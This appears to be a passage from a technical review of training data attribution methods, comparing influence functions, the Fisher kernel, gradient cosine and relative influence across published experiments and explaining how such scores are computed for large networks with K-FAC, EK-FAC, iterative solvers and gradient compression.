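In their first experiment, Khanna and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.22% of all test images correctly, and 98.89% of the 4s and 9s. The researchers used the misclassified 4s and 9s as queries, selected 300 training images with the greedy method, and retrained the network without the first 50, 100, 200 or 300 of them.

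Test accuracy improved when up to 200 images were removed and got worse at 300, perhaps because the removals then included too many useful images. Removing the same number of random images generally lowered accuracy. The researchers also picked out by eye the 50 most badly drawn of the 300 selected images. Removing those 50 helped about as much as removing the algorithm's first 100, but less than removing its first 200. Checking the images by eye therefore achieved a similar gain with half as many removals, though the algorithm found more of the harmful images overall.

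The gains are hard to interpret because the network made so few errors. About 2,000 of the test images are 4s and 9s, so an accuracy of 98.89% means about 22 mistakes, and the improvement on these digits is only a handful of images. Retraining a network can change that many predictions by chance. The results of the random removals may reflect this noise, since deleting 300 of 60,000 images at random should barely affect accuracy.

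The experiment also used the test images both to choose which training images to delete and to measure the benefit. A fairer design would take the queries from a validation set and keep the test set for the final measurement. The objective is also flawed for this task because it selects images that help on the queries as readily as images that hurt, and because it averages 4s misread as 9s with 9s misread as 4s, whose gradients partly cancel.

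### Finding flipped labels

The second experiment repeated Koh and Liang's search for wrong labels in the Enron spam dataset, which has 4,137 training and 1,035 test emails. Khanna and colleagues set aside 500 correctly labelled training emails as a validation set and flipped the labels of 20% of the rest, about 730 emails. They trained a classifier, used its validation errors as queries, and selected training emails with the greedy method. A simulated reviewer then checked the selected emails in order and corrected the flipped labels.

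The baselines were random order and self-influence, which is an email's influence score with itself. After almost any number of checks, the Fisher-kernel method had fixed more flipped labels and produced a more accurate classifier than the baselines. Every method trained on the 500 clean emails, and none had access to the test set.

Khanna and colleagues present this as evidence that the full Fisher kernel can do better than the practical one, which they believe influence functions use. The comparison can't show that, because the methods also used different information. The Fisher method ranked emails by their relation to known errors on clean data. Self-influence needs no validation set, and Koh and Liang chose it because they assumed no clean data was available.

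A fairer baseline would rank the training emails by their influence on the same validation errors, with the most harmful first. If the classifier was a logistic regression, as it was in Koh and Liang's experiment, $H$ and $F$ are equal apart from any penalty on the weights. Any remaining difference would come from how the greedy method selects examples, not from the kernel.

The result is also hard to square with the published objective. Spam detection has two classes, so the objective has the same value whether or not an email's own label is wrong. It can still find flipped emails indirectly, because wrong labels cause errors on similar emails in the validation set. But self-influence uses the label directly and should have an advantage. One possible explanation is that the code added a small constant to the diagonal of $K_{SS}$, a common way to make a matrix easier to invert. The objective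 for one email would then be

$$\frac{\mathbf z_z^2}{K(z,z)+\text{constant}},$$

which favours long gradients, and mislabelled emails tend to have long gradients.

### Summarising a dataset

In the third experiment, Khanna and colleagues tried to choose a small training set that produces nearly as good a model as the full one. They used logistic regression on two datasets. ChemReact has 26,733 chemicals with 100 features each, labeled by whether the chemical is reactive. CovType has 581,012 locations with 54 features each, labeled by whether a particular type of tree grows there. For CovType, they used a random subset of 20,000 training points, which gave about the same performance as the full set.

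They trained a model on the training data, used a validation set as the queries, and selected training subsets of several sizes with the Fisher kernel. They compared these with random subsets and with *coresets*, which are small weighted subsets that approximate the likelihood of the full dataset. On both datasets, models trained on the Fisher-kernel subsets assigned a clearly higher likelihood to the test labels than models trained on coresets or random subsets of the same size.

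Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that coresets have a different purpose. Coresets are meant to save computation, so they must be quick to build, whereas the Fisher method starts by training a model on the data it will summarise. A coreset also approximates the training likelihood and does not use a validation set.

It is unclear why the method works when the queries are a whole validation set. When training reaches a minimum, the average gradient over the training set is zero, so it is close to zero over a validation set from the same source. For ChemReact, whose validation set has about 2,400 chemicals, the squared length of the mean query would be roughly 0.05 if the model were correct, compared with an average of 100 for a single chemical. The method would then be choosing examples to reproduce a vector that is mostly sampling noise. This problem doesn't arise when the queries are all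 errors, because their gradients don't average out in the same way.

The kernel's dimension also limits how many examples the method can select. A logistic regression with 100 features has gradients with 100 entries (or 101 with an intercept). After that many selections with linearly independent gradients, their span contains every possible gradient, the objective has reached its maximum, and $K_{SS}$ has no inverse for any larger set. For CovType this happens after about 54 selections. Selecting a larger set requires a change to the published algorithm, such as adding a constant to the diagonal of $K_{SS}$.

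### How influence functions treat groups

The usual way to find the $k$ most influential examples is to take the $k$ with the highest influence scores. Because a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, this choice maximizes the group's score exactly. A better search would not help, because the error comes from using the sum to estimate the group's influence.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a correction. With $u_i=H^{-1}g(z_i)$, removing a group $S$ moves the parameters by about $\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}u_i$. The usual estimate treats the query's loss as a straight line along this move. The correction also includes the curvature of that loss, $H_q$, which gives

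$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-S})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}g(q)^\top u_i+\frac1{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^\top H_q\,u_j.$$

The second sum has a term for every pair of examples. In logistic regression, the term for two examples with similar inputs is positive when their labels agree and negative when they differ. Adding examples to the training set instead changes the sign of the first sum but not the second. Similar examples are then worth less together than separately if their labels agree, and more if their labels differ.

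In the eight-point regression from earlier, removing both points with target $+1$ and retraining raises the query's loss by 1.5. The sum of their scores predicts a rise of 0.5, and the pairwise terms add 0.125, for a total of 0.625. Most of the error remains because the formula still assumes that the parameters move in proportion to the number of points removed, so it predicts a move of 0.5 when the actual move is 1. An earlier correction by Basu, You and Feizi addresses this source of error, but it was unstable in the experiments of *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*.

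Those experiments compared the estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small residual network. The examples in each group were chosen to be similar, a case where summed scores are known to do badly. The pairwise correction gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the plain sum.

The correction also helped choose data to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. From about 270,000 instruction examples, each method selected 13,534 for each of seven tasks. The average test score was 57.3 with summed influence scores, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selection by summed influence scored 19.4, compared with 46.8 for random selection. The main reason seems to be that summed influence selects redundant examples. In a smaller test on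 handwritten digits, the small sets it chose came from only a few of the ten classes.

The greedy rule for influence functions resembles the Fisher-kernel rule of Khanna and colleagues, since both reduce the value of a candidate that overlaps with earlier picks. But the influence version keeps the sign and length of each gradient, and its penalty depends on the size of the group. For $k$ examples chosen from $n$, the summed scores grow in proportion to $k/n$ and the pairwise terms in proportion to $k^2/n^2$. The penalty is therefore negligible for a few examples out of millions, and two copies of a page both keep almost their full score. In the Fisher method, the second copy adds exactly zero value however large the training set is. This is useful for someone who wants a short, varied list, but a person trying to delete harmful data may find one copy of a bad example and miss all the others.

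## Which score picks training examples that resemble the query?

Someone who asks why a model labelled a photograph "dog" probably expects to see training photographs of similar dogs. *Evaluation Criteria for Instance-based Explanation* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of how often attribution scores pick such examples. The Fisher kernel and the influence function both did badly because a few training examples with very long gradients got the top score for almost every query. The gradient cosine, the gradient dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients, did best.

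This is a historical result on small models. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, by the same researchers, extended the study in 2021 but still used only classifiers that are tiny by present standards. The explanation for the failure applies more generally than the measured results because it follows from the formulas.

### Three tests of resemblance

The 2021 version used six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), questions (TREC), news headlines (AGNews) and two tables of numerical features (Vehicle and Segment). For each dataset, Hanawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, none with more than about 31,000 parameters. For CIFAR-10 they also trained MobileNetV2, an image network with 2.2 million parameters. The training sets were small too, with 5,500 digits and 5,000 photographs. They drew 500 queries, found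 the training example that each score ranked highest for each query, and repeated the procedure ten times.

In the *identical class test*, the highest-scoring training example must have the label the model predicted for the query. The query's gradient also uses the predicted label, because the aim is to explain the prediction even when it is wrong.

The *identical subclass test* is harder. The researchers randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two new ones, A and B, and trained a model to tell them apart. If the 7s end up in class A along with several other digits, the top example for a 7 must be another 7 to pass, although the model never saw the label "7". The test uses only queries the model classified correctly.

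A score passes the *model randomisation test* if it ranks the training examples differently for the trained model than for a randomly initialised one. The test is needed because a score that ignores the model can do well on the other tests. For example, the cosine similarity between raw pixel values found the right subclass for 95% of handwritten digits, but it fails the randomisation test because its ranking is the same for every model.

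The average success rates on the class and subclass tests were:

| Score | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Relative influence is a normalised influence score proposed by Barshan and colleagues. The averages are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers skipped the scores that require inverting a matrix for MobileNetV2, where the inversion took too long. The subclass averages for the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine include that network. Without it they would be 0.42 and 0.77, which leaves the order unchanged.

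The gradient cosine's near-perfect result on the class test is weak evidence of resemblance, because the gradient of a training example depends on its label, which is what the test checks. Picking a random training example with the predicted label would score 1.000. The subclass test is more informative because the original classes are hidden from the model. With logistic regression, the gradient cosine succeeded on this test for 98% of the digits but only 39% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. With both networks on CIFAR-10, the cosine between the networks' hidden activations did better than the gradient cosine, at 0.50 against 0.43 for the small network and 0.71 against 0.54 for MobileNetV2.

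### Long gradients win almost every comparison

The 2020 version of the study included an even simpler test, in which the query was a training example that the model classified correctly and the score had to rank that same example as most relevant. The Fisher kernel had a success rate of 0.00 on every dataset and model. The influence function's success rate was between 0.35 and 0.62 with logistic regression and at most 0.02 with networks. The gradient dot product never got above 0.11.

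All three scores are dot products of gradients, rescaled by $F^{-1/2}$ for the Fisher kernel, by $H^{-1/2}$ for the influence score and not at all for the gradient dot product. Write $v(z)$ for the resulting vector and $\alpha_z$ for its angle to $v(q)$, so that each score equals $\|v(q)\|\,\|v(z)\|\cos\alpha_z$. The length of $v(q)$ is the same for every candidate. A good match $a$ therefore loses to a poor match $b$ whenever $\|v(a)\|\cos\alpha_a<\|v(b)\|\cos\alpha_b$. Since a cosine is at most 1, $a$ is certain to lose if

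$$\|v(a)\|<\|v(b)\|\cos\alpha_b.$$

This condition doesn't depend on the direction of $v(a)$, so $b$ can score higher than $a$ even if $v(a)$ points in the same direction as the query. If $v(b)$ is 20 times as long as $v(a)$, then $b$ scores higher whenever the cosine between $v(b)$ and the query exceeds 0.05, which allows an angle of up to 87 degrees. When the query is $a$, the cosine between $v(a)$ and the query is 1, and $b$ scores higher exactly when the condition holds.

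Gradient lengths vary this much in any classifier that fits most of its data well. In the spam filter, for example, the gradient of a training email with a wrong-label probability of 0.9 is 45 times as long as that of an equally long email with a wrong-label probability of 0.02. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the lengths for the small CIFAR-10 network and found few extremely long gradients, yet the Fisher kernel, the influence function and the gradient dot product selected only those. The same few images came up for queries from many classes.

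The success rates fit this explanation. On a balanced dataset with ten classes, the success rate would be 10% if the same training example ranked first for every query, and at most 20% if one of the same two examples always ranked first. With the small CIFAR-10 network, the influence function's success rate was 10% and the Fisher kernel's was 20%.

The gradient dot product has a milder version of the same problem. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10, it passed the class test every time but got the subclass right for only 21% of queries, when a random choice among five subclasses would be right 20% of the time. As in Koh and Liang's test with 1s and 7s, the dot product is positive only if the labels agree, so the top-scoring photograph has the right label. Among photographs with that label, the one with the longest gradient tends to score highest.

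The problem also seems to get worse as models get more accurate. The class test results for the gradient dot product include five networks with published accuracies. Its success rates were between 0.26 and 0.49 on the three networks with accuracies of 86% or more, and 0.71 and 0.76 on the two with accuracies just above 70%. We would expect this if accurate networks leave most examples with tiny gradients and a few badly fitted ones with large gradients. But five networks on four datasets are too few to rule out other explanations.

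### Why the cosine favours the query's class

Dividing by both lengths removes the advantage of long gradients. It also has a helpful effect on labels. In softmax regression, where the gradient is $r\,x^\top$, the gradient cosine splits into a cosine between residuals and a cosine between inputs:

$$\cos\big(g(q),g(z)\big)=\cos(r_q,r_z)\,\cos(x_q,x_z).$$

The residual has a negative entry at the example's label and positive entries everywhere else. If the query and the training example have the same label, their residuals have the same sign in every position, so the cosine between them can't be negative. If the labels differ, the positions of those two labels contribute negative terms, and the cosine is often negative. The cat photograph from earlier has probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fish. Its residual has a cosine of 1 with the residual of a copy labelled "cat", and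 −0.93 with that of a copy labelled "dog".

The dot product of the residuals has the same sign as their cosine, so the signs alone don't explain why the cosine does better. Suppose the query is that photograph with the label "cat", and two training photographs share that label. One closely matches the query in its inputs, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.98 for cat and 0.01 each for dog and fish. The other is an odd-looking cat, to which the model gives 0.1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for fish.

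| Training photograph | Residual | Dot product with the query's residual | Cosine with the query's residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.012 | 0.96 |
| Odd-looking cat | (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The dot product ranks the odd-looking cat higher unless the typical cat's inputs are about 50 times as similar to the query's. With the cosine, the two residuals contribute almost equally, so the similarity of the inputs determines the ranking.

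Hanawa and colleagues checked whether residuals matter in the same way in a deep network. For queries to the small CIFAR-10 network, the residual cosine separated training images of the same class from images of a different class. On the subclass test, however, the residual cosine alone did no better than chance, so finding a similar image within the class requires the rest of the gradient.

### Relative influence

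Barshan and colleagues had already arrived at a similar normalisation in a different way. They noted that influence functions tend to return outliers and mislabelled examples, often the same ones for many queries. The influence score compares the effects on the query of separately changing each training example's weight by the same small amount $\epsilon$, but this change can alter the model far more for an outlier than for a typical example. They proposed instead to reweight each example only as far as a fixed limit on the overall change in the model allows, and then to compare the effects on the query.

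In their version for likelihood models, the limit applies to the average squared change in log-likelihood, for labels drawn from the model. Reweighting $z$ by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\epsilon F^{-1}g(z)$, so the loss on another example $z'$ changes by about $-\epsilon\,g(z')^\top F^{-1}g(z)$. The average of $g(z')g(z')^\top$ over the model's labels is $F$, and the constraint becomes

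$$\epsilon^2\,g(z)^\top F^{-1}F\,F^{-1}g(z)=\epsilon^2K(z,z)\le\delta^2,$$

where $K(z,z)$ is the self-similarity under the Fisher kernel and $\delta$ is the limit. The largest permitted reweighting is therefore $\delta/\sqrt{K(z,z)}$. An example with a self-similarity of 100 may be reweighted only a tenth as much as one with a self-similarity of 1. At the limit, the loss on the query changes by $\delta$ times the size of

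$$\frac{K(q,z)}{\sqrt{K(z,z)}}.$$

Relative influence picks training examples that resemble the query. For a given query, it is proportional to the cosine between the rescaled gradients of the query and the training example. The greedy method of Khanna and colleagues maximises the square of this cosine when it selects one example for one query. In their experiments, Barshan and colleagues kept the sign and looked only at helpful examples. They also show that the constraint used to derive relative influence amounts to limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the reweighted model.

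A second version limits how far the parameters move, which gives the influence score divided by $\|H^{-1}g(z)\|$. Unlike the likelihood version, it depends on the choice of parameterization. In practice, the two versions returned similar examples.

For 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the influence function of a logistic regression picked only 2,704 different training images as the most helpful, while relative influence picked 8,776. The model gave the true labels of the images picked by influence an average probability of 0.17, compared with 0.94 for those picked by relative influence. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.43 and 0.93.

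Barshan and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the language of a surname and asked why it classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The influence function returned Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Jugai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other Russian names ending in "kov". The misclassified names are probably more useful for cleaning the training data, but they hardly explain why the network classified "Vasyukov" as Russian.

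### Normalising the Fisher kernel and the influence function

Hanawa and colleagues tried the same fix on the failing scores, replacing each dot product of rescaled gradients with a cosine. For the influence function, this gives relative influence. The next table shows success rates on the class test, including those for a customer feedback dataset from the 2020 version.

| Dataset and model | Fisher kernel | Fisher kernel, normalised | Influence function | Influence function, normalised |
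|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| TREC, recurrent network | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Customer feedback, recurrent network | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

Normalisation greatly improved both scores on the text datasets, and also in the subclass test on the two datasets of numerical features. With logistic regression on Vehicle, the Fisher kernel improved from 0.20 to 0.67 and the influence function from 0.54 to 0.91. On Segment, the Fisher kernel improved from 0.10 to 0.96 and the influence function from 0.49 to 0.86. On CIFAR-10, however, the Fisher kernel improved greatly in the class test but the influence function stayed near chance.

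Across the twelve combinations of dataset and model for which all the scores are available, normalisation raised the average subclass success rate from 0.18 to 0.71 for the Fisher kernel, from 0.31 to 0.66 for the influence function, and from 0.42 to 0.77 for the gradient dot product. Normalisation therefore mattered much more than the choice of which matrix to invert, and the gradient dot product, which inverts no matrix, was the best of the three normalised scores.

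A vector's cosine with itself is the highest possible, so a cosine between gradients always passes the test in which the query is a training example. Every normalised score was therefore guaranteed to get 1.00 on that test, but the improvements on the other two tests are evidence that normalising helps.

### Two scores that should have been equal

On the class test with logistic regression, the normalised influence function scored 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on MNIST, while the normalised Fisher kernel scored 0.99 and 0.97. This is puzzling because $H=F$ for this model, so the influence score and the Fisher-kernel score should be equal, with or without normalisation.

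The difference must come from how the researchers computed the scores. Hanawa and colleagues refer to "Fisher information" without giving a formula for the matrix, and they do not report how much damping they used or how they computed the inverse. They mention conjugate gradients, an iterative solver, only to say that it is too slow for MobileNetV2.

The published numbers conflict with two simple explanations for the Fisher-kernel results. The first is that heavy damping had turned the Fisher kernel into the gradient dot product, whose normalised form is the gradient cosine. This would explain why the normalised Fisher kernel scored 0.99. But the unnormalised Fisher kernel scored 0.20 on this test, when it should then have matched the gradient dot product's 1.00.

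The other possibility, that the researchers inverted the empirical Fisher $\hat F$ with very little damping, seems unlikely because the Fisher kernel failed to find any of the queries in the training set. The CIFAR-10 regression had 31,000 parameters and 5,000 training images, so the per-example gradients were probably linearly independent. With very little damping, each training image would then score almost zero with all the others, and the kernel would have found the query. The researchers may instead have used moderate damping or an approximation, such as keeping only the diagonal of the matrix.

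Too little damping could explain why the influence function stayed near chance on photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a set of photographs varies very little in its finest detail. $H$ is then close to zero in the corresponding directions, and its inverse greatly magnifies the gradients' components along them. The rescaled gradients would consist mostly of noise, which normalisation can't remove. This is a guess, but it fits the results of Barshan and colleagues. With damping of 0.1 on their CIFAR-10 network, relative influence returned visually similar photographs of dogs for a photograph of a dog. They also report that using the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian gave similar examples.

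The study therefore can't show whether $F$ or $H$ is the better matrix for finding similar examples. In logistic regression, any gap between the two comes from the implementation, and if the same code produced the scores for the networks, the gaps there may too. The problem doesn't affect the gradient dot product or the gradient cosine, which involve no inverse. Nor does it affect the finding that normalisation usually helps, because that finding compares each score with its own normalised version.

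### Is resemblance the right thing to test?

The main objection to these tests is that a training example from another class can have a large effect on the model's answer. In Koh and Liang's experiment, some dog images helped the model classify a fish, and the class test would count each of them as a failure. A perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect could therefore fail every time, while a method that picks any training example with the right label would pass.

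Hanawa and colleagues justify the tests by the needs of users who want evidence for a prediction and may not trust the model if that evidence is a mislabelled image. They accept that a score that fails the tests may still be good for other work, such as finding errors in the training data, and they ask readers not to use the tests to dismiss new ideas regardless of context.

This defence is reasonable for a typical query that the model gets right, but weaker for an ambiguous one, where a mislabelled neighbour may be the true reason for the prediction and removing it from the explanation could hide that. *AIDE* (2024), a method for choosing explanatory examples, makes the same criticism, that mislabelled and ambiguous training examples come up for almost any query. But it also accepts examples from a contrasting class as valid explanations, because they can show where the model separates the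 two classes.

Normalising a score does not necessarily lose much of the causal effect. Barshan and colleagues took 100 test digits, removed the most helpful training image for each, and retrained their logistic regression from the same random seed.

| How the removed image was chosen | Rise in the query's loss | Change in the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
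| Nearest neighbour in pixels | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

The images chosen by relative influence had about 80% of the effect on the query that those chosen by influence had, and about a tenth of the effect on the model as a whole. The standard errors on the rise in loss are between 0.002 and 0.003, so the gap between influence and relative influence could be due to chance. The nearest neighbours in pixel space had roughly half the effect, which suggests that gradient similarity captures more of what affects the model's predictions than similarity of appearance does.

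*Data-centric Prediction Explanation* (2024) measures the similarity of examples under a trained model with a kernel built from the kernelised Stein discrepancy, a measure of how poorly a model fits a set of data. In experiments on several kinds of classification task, its explanations were more precise and more consistent than those of existing methods, and took less computation.

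## How are these scores computed for large networks?

Computing either score requires the inverse of a $p \times p$ matrix, where $p$ is the number of model parameters. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, which take up 128 exabytes at two bytes each. The training gradients are also too large to store. One gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, so gradients for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues trained on would take up almost 6 exabytes. Recomputing them takes about as much compute as one training pass over the same data. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) estimates that this often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model.

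Fortunately, nobody needs the inverse itself. Write $C$ for whichever curvature matrix a method uses and $\lambda$ for the damping. The score is then

$$v=(C+\lambda I)^{-1}g(q),\qquad \text{score}=v^\top g(z).$$

We solve for the vector $v$ once per query, then take its dot product with each training gradient. The methods below differ in how they choose $C$, approximate $v$, and handle the training gradients.

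### Solving for one query at a time

An iterative solver starts from a guess for $v$ and improves it step by step. It uses $C$ only to multiply vectors, and software can do this for $H$ or $G$ without forming the matrix. Each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

*Conjugate gradient* is the usual solver for large positive-definite systems. It works poorly with estimates from random batches, so each step needs a pass over all the data. It also assumes no negative curvature, so it is unreliable on the Hessian of a deep network. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, tried it on about 600 million parameters of an image-and-text model. As the iterations increased from 10 to 40 to 160, the largest influence score grew from 0.19 to 0.35 to 3.31. The top ten training examples after 10 iterations did not overlap with the top ten after 160. Replacing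 $H$ with $G$ removed the negative curvature, but the solver still did not converge reliably, even with substantial damping.

Koh and Liang used *LiSSA*, which works with random batches. It rests on the geometric series $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, which holds for any number $a$ between 0 and 2. The matrix version leads to the update

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha\big[(C_k+\lambda I)\,v_k-g(q)\big],$$

where $C_k$ is an estimate of $C$ from a fresh batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. The bracket is the error in the equation that $v$ should solve, and each step removes part of it. Koh and Liang applied this to the Hessian. More recent work applies it to $G$.

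$\alpha$ has to be small enough for the direction of highest curvature, which makes progress in flat directions very slow. Starting from zero, $k$ steps cover a fraction $1-(1-\alpha c)^k$ of the distance in a direction with damped curvature $c$. Seven steps cover 99% if $\alpha c=0.5$, but if $\alpha c=0.001$, a hundred steps cover only 10% and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Stopping early therefore gives the flat directions too little weight, much as extra damping would.

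### Factoring each layer

K-FAC replaces the Fisher matrix with an approximation that is easy to invert. It starts from the structure of the gradient in a single layer. Let $a$ be the layer's input on some example and $s$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight matrix is $s\,a^\top$, as in softmax regression. Written as one long vector, it is the *Kronecker product* $a\otimes s$, which multiplies each entry of $a$ by the whole of $s$. The layer's part of the Fisher matrix is then

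$$F_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[ss^\top\big]=A\otimes S.$$

The approximation assumes that $a$ and $s$ are statistically independent. K-FAC also treats different layers as independent, so it drops every entry that couples one layer to another.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. $A$ and $S$ have a million entries each and together take up 8 megabytes. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so multiplying it by a gradient $V$ in the shape of the weight matrix gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. Inverting the two small matrices takes roughly 2 billion operations, compared with $10^{18}$ for the full matrix.

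To compute $s$, Grosse and colleagues keep the training text as the input but sample each next-token label from the model's own predictions. They therefore approximate the true $F$, which equals $G$ for a language model.

K-FAC's independence assumption can fail badly. For example, a layer with a single weight might have input $a=1$ and output derivative $s=0.1$ on half of the examples, and $a=0.1$ and $s=1$ on the other half. The squared gradient is 0.01 on every example, so $F=0.01$. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$, which is 0.505, by the average of $s^2$, also 0.505, and gets 0.255, which is 25 times too high. Hong and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which weights that rarely activate may also rarely receive large gradients, a relationship K-FAC cannot represent.

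EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them afresh. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. The approximation is

$$F_{\text{layer}}\approx(Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top,\qquad \Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\Big[\big((Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top g\big)_i^2\Big],$$

where $g$ is the layer's gradient at a sampled label and $\Lambda$ is diagonal. For the single weight, this gives the correct 0.01. With more weights the directions themselves may be wrong, and EK-FAC has no way of fixing those. For the layer with a million weights, it stores two eigenvector matrices and the diagonal of $\Lambda$, or 3 million numbers in all. Damping is simple too, since one only has to add $\lambda$ to each entry of the diagonal.

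The correction matters more in transformers, the standard architecture for language models, because each layer applies the same weights to every token, so its gradient is a sum over tokens. The curvature for 512 tokens would be 512 times that of one token if the terms of the sum were independent with mean zero, and $512^2$ times if they were identical. Real text falls between these, probably at different points for grammar and for topic. Grosse and colleagues fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then fit $\Lambda$ to the exact summed gradients.

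They also left out the attention layers and computed influence only for the multilayer-perceptron weights, which make up most of the total. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* tested this shortcut on a small model with about 1.2 million multilayer-perceptron weights and 0.4 million attention weights. The attention weights were 25% of the total but accounted for 14.5% of the influence. Leaving them out cut scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds, but fitting the factors took over an hour either way.

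EK-FAC makes $v$ quick to compute, but scoring the training set still requires the dot product of $v$ with every training gradient. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. The first scores only the 10,000 sequences with the most relevant words in common with the query, so it misses any influential text that is worded differently. The second computes each training gradient once and uses it for many queries before discarding it. To fit hundreds of query vectors in memory, they replaced each layer's part of $v$ with a matrix of rank 32, which changed the scores very little.

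Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine EK-FAC with the iterative approach. Their algorithm, ASTRA, uses the EK-FAC matrix $\hat G$ as a *preconditioner*, which rescales every step so that flat and steep directions progress at similar speeds:

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha\,(\hat G+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G_k+\lambda I)\,v_k-g(q)\big].$$

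$G_k$ is the estimate of $G$ from the current batch, and $\tilde\lambda$ is a separate damping term for the preconditioner. If $v_0=0$, $\alpha=1$ and $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC solution. Later steps correct it towards the solution for the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the coupling between layers that EK-FAC ignores.

Suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvature at twice its true value in the flat direction that needed 3,000 steps. Each step then halves the remaining distance, so seven steps cover 99% of the total. If EK-FAC instead estimates the curvature at less than half its true value, full steps overshoot and the error grows, so $\alpha$ has to be smaller. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ASTRA needed hundreds of iterations per query, while LiSSA can need thousands.

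### Compressing the gradients

Another approach is to shrink every gradient first. Multiply it by a fixed matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $p$ columns, where $k$ is much smaller than $p$, and store the result $\phi(z)=P\,g(z)$. The score becomes

$$\phi(q)^\top\big(PCP^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\phi(z).$$

The matrix now has only $k^2$ entries, and the stored gradients can be reused for any number of later queries. If the entries of $P$ are random, dot products between gradients stay approximately the same with high probability, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

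With $C=F$ and no damping, this is the exact Fisher kernel of a smaller model, whose parameters are $\hat\theta+P^\top\omega$ and in which only the $k$ numbers in $\omega$ can change. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\omega$ is $P\,g(z)$ and the Fisher matrix is $PFP^\top$. Compared with the original kernel, compression can lower an example's self-similarity but never raise it, because the kernel no longer counts movement outside the span of $P$'s rows. Whether a given method computes a compressed Fisher kernel depends on the matrix it inverts.

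TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, goes through five steps:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters. For a classifier with two classes, this turns it into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Compress those gradients with a random $P$.
3. Compute the score below for every training example.
4. Repeat for several models trained on random subsets of the data, and average.
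5. Shrink all scores towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest to exactly zero.

The score in the third step is

$$\tau(q,z)=\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-\pi_z).$$

Here $\pi_z$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of $z$, and $\phi$ is the compressed gradient of the log-odds of that label. The rows of $\Phi$ are the vectors $\phi$ for all training examples. Multiplying the gradient of the log-odds by $1-\pi_z$ gives the gradient of the loss, up to sign.

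The Fisher matrix of the logistic regression would weight each training example by $\pi(1-\pi)$. Park and colleagues dropped these weights because they had little effect in practice. TRAK therefore inverts a Gauss-Newton matrix with all weights equal, as a squared-error regression on the same gradients would. With the weights restored, TRAK would be a compressed Fisher kernel for two classes, but not for three or more, because the log-odds of the correct label do not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels.

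The random matrix is itself an obstacle. For an 8-billion-parameter model and $k$ around 4,000, it would take up 128 terabytes. LoGRA, the method of Choe and colleagues, gets around this with the Kronecker structure of the gradient. It compresses a layer's input with one small matrix and the output derivative with another, and only then multiplies them:

$$(P_{\text{in}}\otimes P_{\text{out}})(a\otimes s)=(P_{\text{in}}\,a)\otimes(P_{\text{out}}\,s).$$

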